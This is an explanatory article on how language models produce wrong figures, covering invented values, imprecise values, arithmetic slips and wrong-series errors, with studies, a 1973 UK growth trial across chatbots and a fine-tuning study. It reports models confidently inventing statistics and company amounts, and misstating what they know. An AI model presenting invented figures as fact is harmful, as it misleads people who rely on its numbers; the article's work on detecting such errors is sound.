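# Wrong numbers in language model answers: invented data, imprecise data and arithmetic mistakes, and how to detect each

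## Three ways a number in an answer can be wrong

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one small piece at a time, following patterns in the large body of writing it learned from. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask them for figures such as last quarter's growth rate, a town's population, a company's market share or the total of a column of expenses, and sometimes the figure they get is wrong. This is usually called hallucination, a term too broad to help anyone checking a figure. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) note in *Benford's Curse* that researchers have no agreed definition of a "numerical hallucination", and that the term covers miscounts, miscopied numbers and invented values.

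A *fabrication* is a figure that matches no published value for the thing asked about. A *low-precision value* is close to a real published value but does not equal it at the precision stated or needed. An *arithmetic error* is a wrong result calculated from correct inputs by a correct method. These three categories do not cover the *wrong-series error*, a real published figure that answers a different question, such as annual growth when the user asked for quarterly growth. A wrong-series error can pass checks that catch the others.

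### How a model produces a number

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, explains that the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far, and then draws one at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often. It produces numbers the same way. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models split every number into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open-weight models have a token for every number of up to three digits. A model may therefore write 18,540 digit by digit, or as 18, a comma and 540. Controlled experiments cited in the same paper found that models did arithmetic better with single-digit tokens.

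Because the model samples digits, a wrong number can partly reflect how common each digit is in ordinary text. Shao and colleagues gave six open-weight models arithmetic problems whose correct answers used all ten digits equally often. Mistral-7B, a small and old model, often wrote the digit 1 more than 12% of the time, where 10% would have been right, and it wrote too few 8s and 9s. The bias towards small digits was even stronger at the first wrong digit of a wrong answer. Small digits are also the most common in the kind of web text that models train on. The percentages may not carry over to current systems, but the results show that a number can look ordinary and still reflect little beyond how common its digits are.

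Why a model is more likely to give one figure than another depends on where it gets the figure. In *recall*, the model produces the figure from its training, without looking anything up. Crane and colleagues tested recall in Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, without a search engine. Its quarterly figures for US unemployment and consumer prices were close to the true values back to the Second World War. For growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, it caught most booms and recessions but missed many of the swings from quarter to quarter. It also gave different answers when asked repeatedly about the same quarter's growth.

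*Retrieval* means fetching a document or data table and answering from it. A model can also call a tool. It writes out a calculation, a separate program runs it, and the result is added to the text before the model continues. In both cases the model still has to copy the number into its answer, and it can copy the wrong one. When Shao and colleagues asked a small Llama model to double the last term of a sequence ending in 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, it named 1.81 as the last term.

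A reader can't tell from the sentence "The region had 7.62 births per thousand people" whether the model remembered the figure, read it in a table, calculated it or made it up. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dated US facts such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions, with a few candidate answers for each. On the facts that the researchers counted as evidence of knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right answer 76% of the time, where chance would give about 27%. When the options also included a statement of knowing or not knowing, it chose "I know this value" for only 38% of the full set. It was right on 61% of the facts it had said it did not know. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, but the result gives no reason to accept a model's account of its sources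 in place of a check.

### A region with 18,540 births

A made-up case shows the difficulty. A region has 2,431,870 inhabitants and recorded 18,540 births last year. Dividing births by population and multiplying by 1,000 gives 7.62 births per thousand people. A model could miss that figure in at least these ways:

| What went wrong | Births used | Population used | Rate given | Absolute error | Relative error |
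|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented births | 21,300 | 2,431,870 | 8.76 | 1.14 | 15% |
| Rounded inputs | 19,000 | 2.4 million | 7.92 | 0.30 | 4% |
| Slip in the division | 18,540 | 2,431,870 | 7.26 | 0.36 | 5% |

The absolute error is the distance between the stated figure and the correct one, in the same units as the figure. The relative error is that distance divided by the correct figure. When the figure is a percentage, the absolute error is in percentage points. If an answer gives growth as 0.6% when it was 0.4%, the absolute error is 0.2 percentage points and the relative error is 50%. When the correct figure is close to zero, a small absolute error can be a very large relative error, so it helps to give both.

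Neither measure identifies the kind of error. The rounded inputs and the arithmetic slip produce errors of almost the same size, and an invented count of 18,700 births would have given 7.69, which is closer to the correct rate than either. A reader who sees only "7.92 per thousand" cannot tell whether an error occurred, or which kind.

A reader can tell the cases apart when the answer shows its inputs and working. Recomputation, which means repeating the calculation with a calculator or program from the stated inputs, does not expose the invented count, because 21,300 divided by 2,431,870 is 8.76 per thousand, as the answer states. Only looking up the births reveals the error. Recomputation does expose the arithmetic slip, where both inputs match the records but a calculator returns 7.62 and the answer has 7.26, with two digits swapped.

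The rounded inputs are harder to judge, because each is a fair rounding and the division is right. The problem is the last two digits of the result. The inputs have two significant figures each (digits that carry information about a quantity's size, counted from the first nonzero digit), but the answer has three. If "19,000" means anything from 18,500 to 19,500 births, and "2.4 million" anything from 2.35 to 2.45 million people, the rate could be between 7.55 and 8.30, so the inputs support only "about 8".

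### When a rounded figure is fair

Rounding is not an error in itself, so a checker needs a rule for when it becomes one. The *rounding test* accepts a stated figure if

|stated − published| ≤ ½ × one unit in the last stated digit.

If the published figure is 7.62, an answer of 7.6 passes because it is 0.02 away and the limit is 0.05. An answer of 8 also passes because it is 0.38 away and the limit is 0.5. An answer of 7.7 fails because it is 0.08 away and the limit is 0.05. An answer of 7.92 also fails because it is 0.3 away and the limit for two decimal places is 0.005. The test also catches digits that nobody published. If the statistical office gave only 7.6, an answer of 7.62 fails because it is 0.02 away and the limit is 0.005.

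A whole number ending in zeros may be rounded or exact, and the digits alone do not show which the writer meant. For example, "19,000 births" may be correct to the nearest thousand but wrong as an exact count. A correctly rounded figure can also be too imprecise for its purpose. Growth of "0%" is a fair rounding of 0.4%, but it does not tell the reader whether the economy grew. This is why the definition of a low-precision value includes the precision stated *or needed*.

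Researchers often use a fixed tolerance instead, and this choice affects what they report. Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, asked four open-weight models about national AI indicators, accepted any number within 10% of the reference value, and counted confident numbers further off as fabrications. By that rule, 71.8% of 35,880 answers were fabrications, and the models almost never declined to answer. But the rule would accept both 7.92 and 7.26 in the births example, and it would count an imprecisely recalled number that was 12% off as a fabrication. The 71.8% is therefore best read as the share of answers that gave a confident number more than 10% off, whatever the cause.

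No tolerance removes the difficulty entirely, because a guess can be close to the truth by luck. In Qian and colleagues' data, choosing the option nearest to the previous month's value gave the right answer for 47% of the numerical facts, and they left those facts out when measuring knowledge. The terms "fabrication" and "low-precision value" describe how a figure compares with the published record, not how the model produced it, which often nobody can determine.

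### The official figure can change

All these tests compare the stated figure with a reference. For public statistics, the natural reference is the *official figure*, the value published by the body responsible for the statistic. The official figure can itself be wrong, because statisticians estimate many quantities from samples and incomplete returns, and a census misses some households. It can also depend on the definition used. For example, the usual US inflation rate is published with and without seasonal adjustment, and the two can differ slightly for the same month.

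Agencies also revise their figures. A *vintage* is the edition of a statistic as published on a given date. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes an advance estimate of a quarter's GDP, then a second and a third. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) relies on an archive that preserves these vintages so that researchers can see what officials knew at the time. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) gives the average number of revisions per observation for several US series: 12.9 for payroll employment, 10.3 for GDP and 1.9 for unemployment. Consumer price inflation was revised five times on average, but by very small amounts.

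An answer can therefore match one vintage but not another. If the user wants the current figure and receives the first estimate, the number is real but isn't the one requested, so it belongs with the wrong-series errors. Crane and colleagues also found evidence that the model's GDP figures mixed first estimates with later revisions, whichever they asked for. Such a blend may match no vintage, and if it is close to them, it is a low-precision value.

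Models rarely specify which vintage of the data a figure comes from. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy? (2026)* examined 7,078 short explanations that GPT-5 gave with its estimates of current economic indicators, and 12.1% stated the vintage used. Models also recall outdated versions outside economics. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) asked five models, without giving them documents, about official texts that were later corrected. Of the 127 answers that committed to one version, 57 gave the uncorrected one. Only some of the corrections concerned numbers, but models can recall a superseded figure in the same way.

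Anyone who checks a number should record the source and which release of the data they used. Qian and colleagues scored answers about economic series against the first published values, so an answer they marked right could be wrong according to today's table.

### A real figure for a different question

Suppose the made-up region had 7.92 births per thousand the year before last. An answer of 7.92 for last year might come from rounded inputs or be an accurate figure for the wrong year. A checker who searches for the number will find it in an official table and may not check which year it is for.

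In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of error with questions about Indian mutual funds. One fund returned 14.72% a year over three years to investors who bought it directly and 13.97% to those who bought through a distributor and pay higher fees. Both figures are correct, but the right answer to "What are the returns of this fund?" depends on which version the investor holds.

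In one experiment, three models answered questions using a lookup tool. They got 7 of 126 answers wrong when the tool returned every candidate figure with a clear label, and 96 of 126 wrong when it returned a single, vaguely named record whose figure was not the quantity asked for. One question asked for the net inflow into equity funds, which is the money invested minus the money withdrawn. GPT-4.1 received a figure named "growth" and reported an inflow of 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is ten million). That figure was the month's change in the funds' assets, which also moves with share prices. The actual inflow was 29,329 crore.

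GPT-4.1 is an old model, and results for newer ones vary. Under the same conditions, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 38 wrong answers out of 126 and mostly pointed out that the records lacked the answer or asked a question back, while four other models gave between 99 and 113 wrong answers. Yadav and colleagues chose records that did not contain the answer, so these counts show how the error arises but not how often users encounter it.

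A small difference between data series can reverse a conclusion. A category of large-company funds had returned 8.2%. The Nifty 50, an index of large Indian companies, had returned 7.6% counting share prices alone and 8.9% with dividends reinvested. Indian rules require comparison with the second figure, which the funds trailed, but all nine answers to the question cited 7.6% and said the funds had beaten the index.

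Retrieval doesn't prevent this error, because the number is in the retrieved data, and a check that only looks for it there will pass the answer. The check also has to establish what the number measures. When Yadav and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol judge the answers with the data in view, it identified 23 of 44 mislabelled figures. It identified 40 when it also had a description of what each data field measured.

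### How other researchers sort the errors

Published classifications use different categories, usually because they cover more than numbers. In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B, both now well out of date, plain questions about 2,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, without supplying any documents. GPT-4o was wrong on 16.5% of the English questions about quantities. Across all kinds of facts, 34% of the wrong answers confused one entity with another, 28% substituted a wrong date, such as a death date for a birth date, and 24% were "value distortions", such as a wrong number in the right unit. The remaining 14% included fabricated values with no clear source of confusion.

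Entity confusion and date substitution are similar to the wrong-series error, since the answer may be true of a different entity or date. Value distortion covers both small and large errors, so it can include both imprecise values and invented ones. There is no category for arithmetic mistakes, as expected, since each question asks for a single stored fact.

ErrorAtlas, a much broader scheme, has 17 categories. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, built it by having a language model diagnose about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 sets of test questions. Computation errors made up 8.45% of the failures, factual errors 5.72% and unit conversion errors 1.82%. "Factual error" covers both inaccurate and fabricated information, so it does not separate imprecise figures from invented ones. "Computation error" is wider than arithmetic error as defined here. One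 example is a geometry answer of 166 instead of 48, caused by a formula that did not apply to the problem. The calculation itself may have been correct, in which case repeating it would not reveal the error and someone would have to check the method.

ErrorAtlas also records only the first major error in each answer, because that error often causes later steps to go wrong. This is sensible for comparing models, but it makes correcting a figure harder. If a model invented the number of births in the region and then divided incorrectly, ErrorAtlas would record only the invented number. An editor who corrected the count but kept the faulty division would still publish a wrong rate.

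## Quarterly UK growth in 1973: the same question put to many chatbots

On 4 and 5 June 2025, two British data scientists, Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness, asked a range of chatbots and search tools the same question about economic growth. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) lists the replies beside the official answer, so readers can sort these real errors by type.

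The prompt began, "For the UK only, quarter by quarter for 1973 ..." Nellis and Furness took the correct answer from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which compiles the UK's GDP figures. They chose a year before the web existed because they assumed only a few statistical sites would carry the data. Several chatbots searched the web before answering. Meta's Llama 3.1 and a small version of DeepSeek's R1 ran offline on a local computer, so they could answer only from their training.

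| Tool | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure (ONS) | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 | |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Copilot, first try | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.30 |
| Copilot, second try | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, first try | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek, online | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 1.53 |
| Duck.ai (GPT-4o mini) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.63 |
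| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.10 |
| DeepSeek, offline | 4 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 2.80 |
| Llama, offline, run 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 1.55 |
| Llama, offline, run 2 | −1.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 2.58 |
| Llama, offline, run 3 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −1.5 | 3.6 | 2.63 |
| Llama, offline, run 4 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −1.9 | 2.8 | 2.53 |
| Google's summary | 9.6 | 6.5 | 5.8 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 13.2 | |

Growth is in per cent. The last column is the average of the four absolute errors, in percentage points. For Copilot's first try, the errors are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.30. The summary at the top of Google's search results gave two alternative figures for each of the last two quarters, so it has no single average. Claude and DuckDuckGo's search assistant gave no figures. Claude's first source was the right ONS page, but Claude had apparently looked at the yearly data rather than the quarterly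 data. ChatGPT also gave no figures when asked again on a later day, and explained how to do the calculation instead.

An answer of zero for every quarter would have had a mean absolute error of 1.60. The error in Llama's best run is only slightly lower, and the error in Perplexity's reply is higher. Most of the error comes from the first quarter, when the economy grew by an exceptional 4.9%. Perplexity, Duck.ai, the online DeepSeek and all four Llama runs put growth in that quarter at 1.7% or less. Those rates would be normal in most years, so they would not make a reader suspicious.

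The trial can't show how often chatbots get statistics wrong, because it used one question and recorded between one and four replies from each tool. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, and the products were already changing at the time. According to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, Nellis said that Google's chatbot and search summary had disagreed in the summer but agreed by September. The replies are more useful as examples of different kinds of error.

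### Invented growth rates

Llama gave a different set of quarterly growth figures for 1973 in each of its four runs. Its figures for the last quarter were 0.6%, −0.9%, 3.6% and 2.8%. None of the four sets matches the official one, and this much disagreement suggests fabrication. A single run would have been harder to judge. The first run's third-quarter figure of −0.7% is only 0.2 points from the official figure and could pass for an imprecise value on its own. The later runs gave 1.9%, −1.5% and −1.9% for that quarter, so the first run's close match looks like luck.

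The offline DeepSeek model wrote out its working, so its errors are easier to trace. It started from growth of about 5–6% for the whole year. This was a fair approximation of the 6.5% given in FRED's *National Accounts*, a set of tables on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data site. The model first tried dividing the year's growth into quarters of 2%, 0.5%, 3% and −1%, which it added up to "around 6%" instead of 4.5%. After several more attempts, it made up a GDP of £250 billion for the end of 1972, based the next four quarters on that figure, and got growth of 4%, 3%, 5% and −2%. It again put the year's growth at about 6%, but those four rates compound to 10.2%.

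One reply therefore contained an imprecise annual rate, four invented quarterly rates and at least two arithmetic mistakes. The final answer included a warning that the quarterly rates were hypothetical and a recommendation to look up official data, but neither carries over if someone copies only the four numbers into a table.

### Google's summary: real figures, wrong series

Google's search summary looks like the worst reply, with growth of 9.6% in a quarter when the economy grew by 4.9%. Yet its figures have a better pedigree than Llama's. One clue is the 3.7% for the fourth quarter. Compounding the four official quarterly rates gives

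1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 ≈ 1.037,

so GDP at the end of 1973 was 3.7% higher than a year earlier. If the summary had used growth on a year earlier throughout, its other figures should match that series too. The October 2024 edition on FRED makes the comparison possible:

| Quarter of 1973 | Google's summary | Growth on previous quarter | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 9.6 |
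| Q2 | 6.5 | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| Q3 | 5.8 or 3.4 | −0.9 | 5.8 |
| Q4 | 3.7 or 13.2 | −0.4 | 3.7 |

The figures for three quarters match. The 6.5% for the second quarter doesn't, but it equals growth for 1973 as a whole. The two alternative figures match growth in GDP at current prices, which includes inflation. On that measure, FRED shows GDP rising 3.4%, from £19.874 billion in the second quarter to £20.558 billion in the third. Fourth-quarter GDP was £21.315 billion, 13.2% more than the £18.832 billion a year earlier.

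Three figures match the same series, each in the right quarter, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The matches for 3.4% and 13.2% are weaker evidence, because anyone who tries enough series and enough ways of comparing quarters will eventually match almost any number with one decimal place. Even the 3.7% could also have come from another series, since GDP in current prices rose by 3.7% between the third and fourth quarters. But these are most likely wrong-series errors, with figures from at least two series mixed together.

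The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for the change "quarter by quarter" without saying what to compare each quarter with. An answer that clearly labelled 9.6% as growth on a year earlier would have been defensible. Official labels can also be unclear. One series on ONS's *Gross Domestic Product* page is titled "q-on-q4 growth rate CVM SA %", which a casual reader could easily take for growth on the previous quarter. The distinction matters because the official quarterly figures show the economy shrinking in the second half of 1973, while every figure in Google's summary is positive.

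### The official answer has changed too

ChatGPT's first answer differed from the official one by 0.1 points in each of the first two quarters. The Market Research Society traced the difference to the ONS page ChatGPT cited, where the data ended in 2018. The current page, at an almost identical web address, has revised figures for those two quarters. ChatGPT had accurately reported official figures from an older version of the data, which is a very small wrong-series error under the definitions used here.

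Nellis and Furness suspected that Copilot's first answer also came from a superseded page. If so, it was a different page from ChatGPT's, because the figures don't match. Copilot's figures (5.3, 0.5, −0.7 and −0.1) are 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than the current official ones in all four quarters, possibly because they came from another edition or another measure of GDP. The House of Lords website, which some of the tools cited, also had figures that differed from the ONS's. Until someone finds a published table with Copilot's figures, "low-precision value" is the safer label for them.

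Estimates of growth in 1973 could still change after 2018 because statisticians change their methods and apply the new ones to old data, even though new information about a quarter mostly arrives within a few years. One example is an adjustment for financial services that banks charge for through interest rates instead of fees (ONS, 2016). Over half a century the changes can be large. In October 1973 a minister told the British Parliament that output had risen by 2½% in the first quarter (Hansard, 1973). He added that the three ways of measuring domestic product had diverged, and that the official statisticians considered output the best guide. His figure is not exactly comparable with today's 4.9%, since it was for the output measure alone. Still, a model that had learned the figure from newspapers of the time could answer 2.5%, correctly matching its source.

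Small revisions can also change the result of a check. Google's 5.8% for the third quarter passes the rounding test against the October 2024 edition of year-on-year growth, which has 5.751%. It fails against the June 2026 edition on FRED, where the figure is 5.742%, which rounds to 5.7%. The answers that Nellis and Furness used still match the February 2026 edition of the quarterly series on FRED, where the figures round to 4.9, 0.2, −0.9 and −0.4.

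ONS says its first estimate of a quarter's growth has differed from its estimate three years later by 0.2 points on average. ChatGPT's error of 0.05 points is well below that average and Copilot's 0.30 is not far above it, so it is worth checking whether either figure matches another vintage of the data. An error of two points is too large to be explained by a revision of the usual size.

Nellis told Research Live that the errors were mainly due to search algorithms picking old web pages with out-of-date figures. That fits ChatGPT's reply and possibly Copilot's. It cannot explain the errors from the offline models, which did not search the web, and it explains Google's 9.6% poorly, because that is still close to the current figure for year-on-year growth.

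### Asking again as a test

Llama's figures changed from run to run, which revealed that they were invented. Researchers now use this kind of variation to detect invented figures, by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ. The method needs no reference data, so it can be used when the official figure is not available.

The best-known version is *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which explains the idea with the unfinished sentence "Lionel Messi is a". If Messi appeared often in a model's training text, the model will give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a low one, so it will write "footballer" nearly every time. For "John Smith is a", many continuations are about equally likely, so repeated answers will give different professions. Similarly, a growth rate that appeared often in the training text should come back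 unchanged, while one that the model has to guess should vary.

The procedure begins with the answer to be checked. Manakul and colleagues produced it at a "temperature" of zero, a setting that makes the model favour its likeliest wording instead of drawing at random. They then raised the temperature to 1, which brings the randomness back, and drew 20 more answers to the same prompt. In one of their five ways of comparing the answers, a language model judges whether each new answer supports a given sentence in the original. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average,

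S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀) / 20,

where each x is the result for one of the new answers. A score near 0 means that the answers agree, and a score near 1 suggests that the model made the sentence up.

To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3, now a very old model, write 238 Wikipedia-style passages. People checked all 1,908 sentences and found only 27% accurate. The researchers then measured how well each method ranked the false sentences above the true ones, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one scores about 73, the percentage of sentences that were false. Ranking sentences by the probabilities GPT-3 had assigned to its own words scored 83, and SelfCheckGPT did considerably better than such probability-based methods. SelfCheckGPT also works with chatbots whose probabilities aren't available. But the passages were mostly biographical and people judged whole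 sentences, so the result does not show how well the method detects a wrong figure in an otherwise correct sentence.

### Deciding when two numbers agree

Answers that contain numbers are harder to compare. *SAC3* (2023) describes two usual ways of deciding whether answers agree: by similarity of wording, or by whether one statement follows from the other. Similar wording is poor evidence that two figures agree. "GDP grew by 4.9% in the first quarter" and "GDP grew by 9.4% in the first quarter" differ only in two digits, while "growth was nearly five per cent" shares few words with the first sentence but means almost the same. Word-based scoring is still in use. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) tested a version of SelfCheckGPT that scores an answer by how probable its word sequences are, given the other answers.

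Semantic entropy avoids the problem of wording by grouping answers according to meaning. It builds on work by Kuhn and colleagues from 2023, which Manakul and colleagues describe as attaching probabilities to concepts instead of tokens. In its simplest form, a researcher draws several answers, puts those that mean the same into one group, and calculates

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. If all the answers fall into one group, H is 0. If four answers fall into four groups, H is 2, the maximum for four answers.

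For figures, "means the same" has to mean "within a numerical tolerance". Llama's four answers for the first quarter were 0.5%, −1.5%, −0.8% and −0.7%. If only identical numbers count as equal, there are four groups and H is 2. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, −0.8% and −0.7% form one group and H drops to 1.5. With a tolerance of a full point, that group also includes −1.5% and H is about 0.8. A loose enough tolerance would make these guesses look like knowledge, so the user should set it before looking at the answers, based on the precision they need. For growth rates, which are often close to zero, the tolerance should be in percentage points.

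Matching answers within a tolerance of 0.1 can produce inconsistent groups, because 4.8 matches 4.9 and 4.9 matches 5.0, but 4.8 doesn't match 5.0. A checker can avoid this by comparing every answer with the median. Entropy also ignores how far apart the answers are, so 1%, 2% and 3% score the same as 1%, 20% and 300%. Reporting the lowest and highest answers alongside the entropy solves this.

Answers can be compared only if they use the same unit and the same series. For the last quarter of 1973, "down 0.4%" and "up 3.7%" are both correct, because the first is the change from the previous quarter and the second is the change from a year earlier. A program that compared only the numbers would report a 4.1-point disagreement between two correct answers.

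### When repetition misleads

A wide spread shows that an answer is unreliable, but not how far off it is or in which direction. Llama's answers for the first quarter were all at least 4.4 points too low, even though they covered a range of only 2 points. Its answers for the fourth quarter covered 4.5 points, but the worst error was 4.0. Averaging doesn't correct the first-quarter answers either, since their mean is −0.6%, against an official 4.9%. Nellis and Furness also repeated the question without restarting the session, so Llama's earlier answers were still part of the text it was continuing and could have influenced the later ones. Each repetition should start in a new conversation.

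A more serious weakness is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such errors "self-consistent" and found that all four types of detection method it tested had significant difficulty with them. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but they made just as many self-consistent errors, or more. If that pattern holds for current systems, asking repeatedly will catch a smaller share of their mistakes than it did with GPT-3.

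Retrieval makes consistency a weaker sign of accuracy. A tool that finds the same outdated ONS page every time will answer 5.0% every time. Another may change its answer because the search engine returned its results in a different order or the company updated the product overnight. Copilot's two answers differed by 0.2 to 0.4 points, and the second was exactly right. Such differences are a reason to open the sources and compare them, but they don't show that the model invented anything. Nellis and Furness would prefer to avoid web search and recommend connecting UK data to StatGPT, a tool that queries statistical databases directly.

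Asking a different model can catch some errors that repeating the question misses because, as *Too Consistent to Detect* observes, models often differ in their self-consistent errors. Its proposed detector uses a second model's internal signals and did significantly better on such errors in three model families. Ordinary users can only compare the answers. In the 1973 trial, Gemini's answer and Copilot's second one agreed on all four figures to the decimal, while no two of the far-off replies agreed. Two tools are very unlikely to invent the same four numbers independently, so exact agreement is good evidence of a common source. But two tools that had both found the ONS page ending in 2018 would also have agreed exactly, on 5.0% and 0.1%.

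## Invented company figures in financial summaries

A model that summarises a company report already has the text, so every amount in its summary should appear in that text or follow from it. This makes invented figures easier to count than in answers to questions asked without a source text, because the checker needs no outside statistics. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, counted them in one model's summaries before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of specialised examples.

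Li and Liu used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The versions they compared differ only in their training examples, so the comparison can show how the fault arises. The model is too small and old to show how often current systems invent figures.

One version trained on 1,000 examples of financial writing, such as summaries and lists of risks. Another trained on the same kind of examples plus 500 questions and answers about accounting and 2,000 calculation exercises. Each version then summarised the same 240 texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from 10-K filings, the annual reports that US-listed companies submit to the regulator. Only half of the texts contained amounts, although some of the others had percentages.

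### Overt, covert and implied figures

Li and Liu sort invented figures by how hard they are to detect. An *overt* figure is an amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion", that the source text does not contain. A program can find it by looking for a currency name or symbol next to a number. A *covert-explicit* figure has no currency, as in "3.3 billion", so the program has to extract every such number and search for it in the source. A *covert-implicit* claim implies a quantity without stating an amount, such as "maintained stable debt levels" in a summary of a text that never mentions debt. The program looked for such phrases and checked whether the key word, here "stable", was in the source. Li and Liu also put invented percentages in this group.

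The overt rates are the most reliable, because the program was much better at finding overt figures than the two covert kinds. Two people labelled a sample of the summaries, and where they agreed, the program had missed 1.1% of the overt figures, 46.6% of the covert-explicit ones and 45.7% of the covert-implicit ones. Some of the covert-explicit misses may reflect how people count, since "USD 3.3 billion" also contains "3.3 billion". The program also flagged covert-implicit claims in 17.9% of the original model's summaries, mostly because the model had faithfully repeated a phrase such as "remained stable".

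### How often the amounts were invented

The table gives the share of summaries that the program flagged for at least one overt invented amount.

| Training added to the original model | All 240 texts | 120 texts without amounts | 120 texts with amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 0.8% | 11.7% |
| 1,000 examples of financial writing | 82.5% | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| 3,500 examples of financial writing | 64.6% | – | – |
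| 3,500 examples of writing, accounting and calculation | 90.8% | 90.0% | 91.7% |

After a thousand examples, a model that had almost never invented an amount nearly always did so when the text had none. Even the original model's 5.4% overstates how often it invented amounts, because nearly all of its flagged summaries were of real filings that contained amounts. Li and Liu inspected those summaries by hand and found that the model had copied the amounts correctly.

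The paper's abstract gives 98% for the version in the last row, but the right figure is 90.8%. The counts for the four groups of texts are 80, 28, 76 and 34, which add up to 218 of 240 summaries. The closest figure to 98% in the results is 97.6%, which covers only the summaries containing certain stock phrases. The same addition for the original model gives 15 of 240, or 6.3%, instead of 5.4%. This difference is too small to affect the comparison.

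Fine-tuning on financial writing raised the model's score for lists of key points from 3.8 to 4.9 on a five-point automatic scale, but lowered its score for summaries from 4.7 to 1.6. A company that tested only the lists would have thought the new version was better. Each score comes from only ten samples.

The version in the last row had 3.5 times as many training examples as the one in the second, so quantity alone might have explained its higher rate. Li and Liu tested this with a version trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing only, and its rate was 64.6%. More examples of the same kind therefore did not raise the rate. How far they lowered it is unclear, because this version often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for inventions. Li and Liu attribute the 26-point gap between 64.6% and 90.8% to the accounting and calculation examples. The repetition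 must also affect the gap because it lowers the 64.6% rate, although Li and Liu maintain that it does not.

They also conclude that calculation training made invention worse, but the breakdown supports this only for texts with amounts, where the rate rose from 69.2% to 91.7%. For texts without amounts, it fell from 96.7% to 90.0%. It is safer to conclude only that the training did not solve the problem.

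### Calculating well and leaving a number out

The practice did improve the model's calculations. On 50 financial calculations, the original model never came within 1% of the right answer, while a version trained only on calculation did so 32% of the time, which is still poor. Arithmetic skill can't help, though, when the source gives no amount to work from. If a text reports that revenue rose by 142% but not what the revenue was, the dollar amount can't be calculated, so a good summary doesn't give one.

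Li and Liu call the ability to calculate "numerical competence" and the tendency to leave out figures that lack evidence "numerical discipline". Their exercises trained only competence, because every one required a number and none showed the model when to leave one out.

### The same amounts for unrelated companies

One of the real excerpts gave a 142% rise in data center revenue for fiscal year 2025 but no amounts. The original model's summary kept the 142%. After training on financial writing, the model produced a summary with revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13%, an operating cash flow of USD 1038 million and a decline in operating income. The version with calculation training also gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, but with growth of 11% and an operating cash flow of USD 1011 million. It put the growth in data center revenue at 14%, about a tenth of the real rate.

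Li and Liu found the same amounts in summaries of unrelated texts. They call this "template injection", meaning that the model inserts memorised amounts whatever the text contains.

| Amount in the summary | After 1,000 examples of financial writing | After writing, accounting and calculation |
|---|---|---|
| USD 3.3 billion | 37% | 2% |
| USD 1033 million | 28% | 0% |
| USD 138 million | 18% | 27% |
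| USD 1.3 billion | 14% | 24% |
| USD 1038 million | 14% | 0% |
| USD 1011 million | 0% | 50% |
| USD 1.8 billion | 0% | 17% |
| USD 1111 million | 0% | 12% |

The original model's summaries contained none of them. Because USD 1011 million appears in half of the summaries, a reader can tell without looking up any company that the model is inventing it. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" was even more common, appearing in 97% of summaries after training on financial writing and 80% after the fuller training.

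Li and Liu think the model learned that financial summaries usually contain revenue, growth and cash flow, and supplied each item whether or not it was in the source. They have not established which training examples the amounts came from.

### Why the invented amounts have so many 1s

The eight amounts in the table contain only the digits 0, 1, 3 and 8, and 12 of their 25 digits are 1s. The bias towards small digits that Shao and colleagues measured may explain part of this. They trace it to Benford's law, which gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d as

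P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

About 30% of numbers should therefore begin with 1, and fewer than 5% with 9. The law holds for many kinds of real data, including economic records. Shao and colleagues counted the digits in a 22.4-terabyte collection of text used to train open models and found that they closely matched the law.

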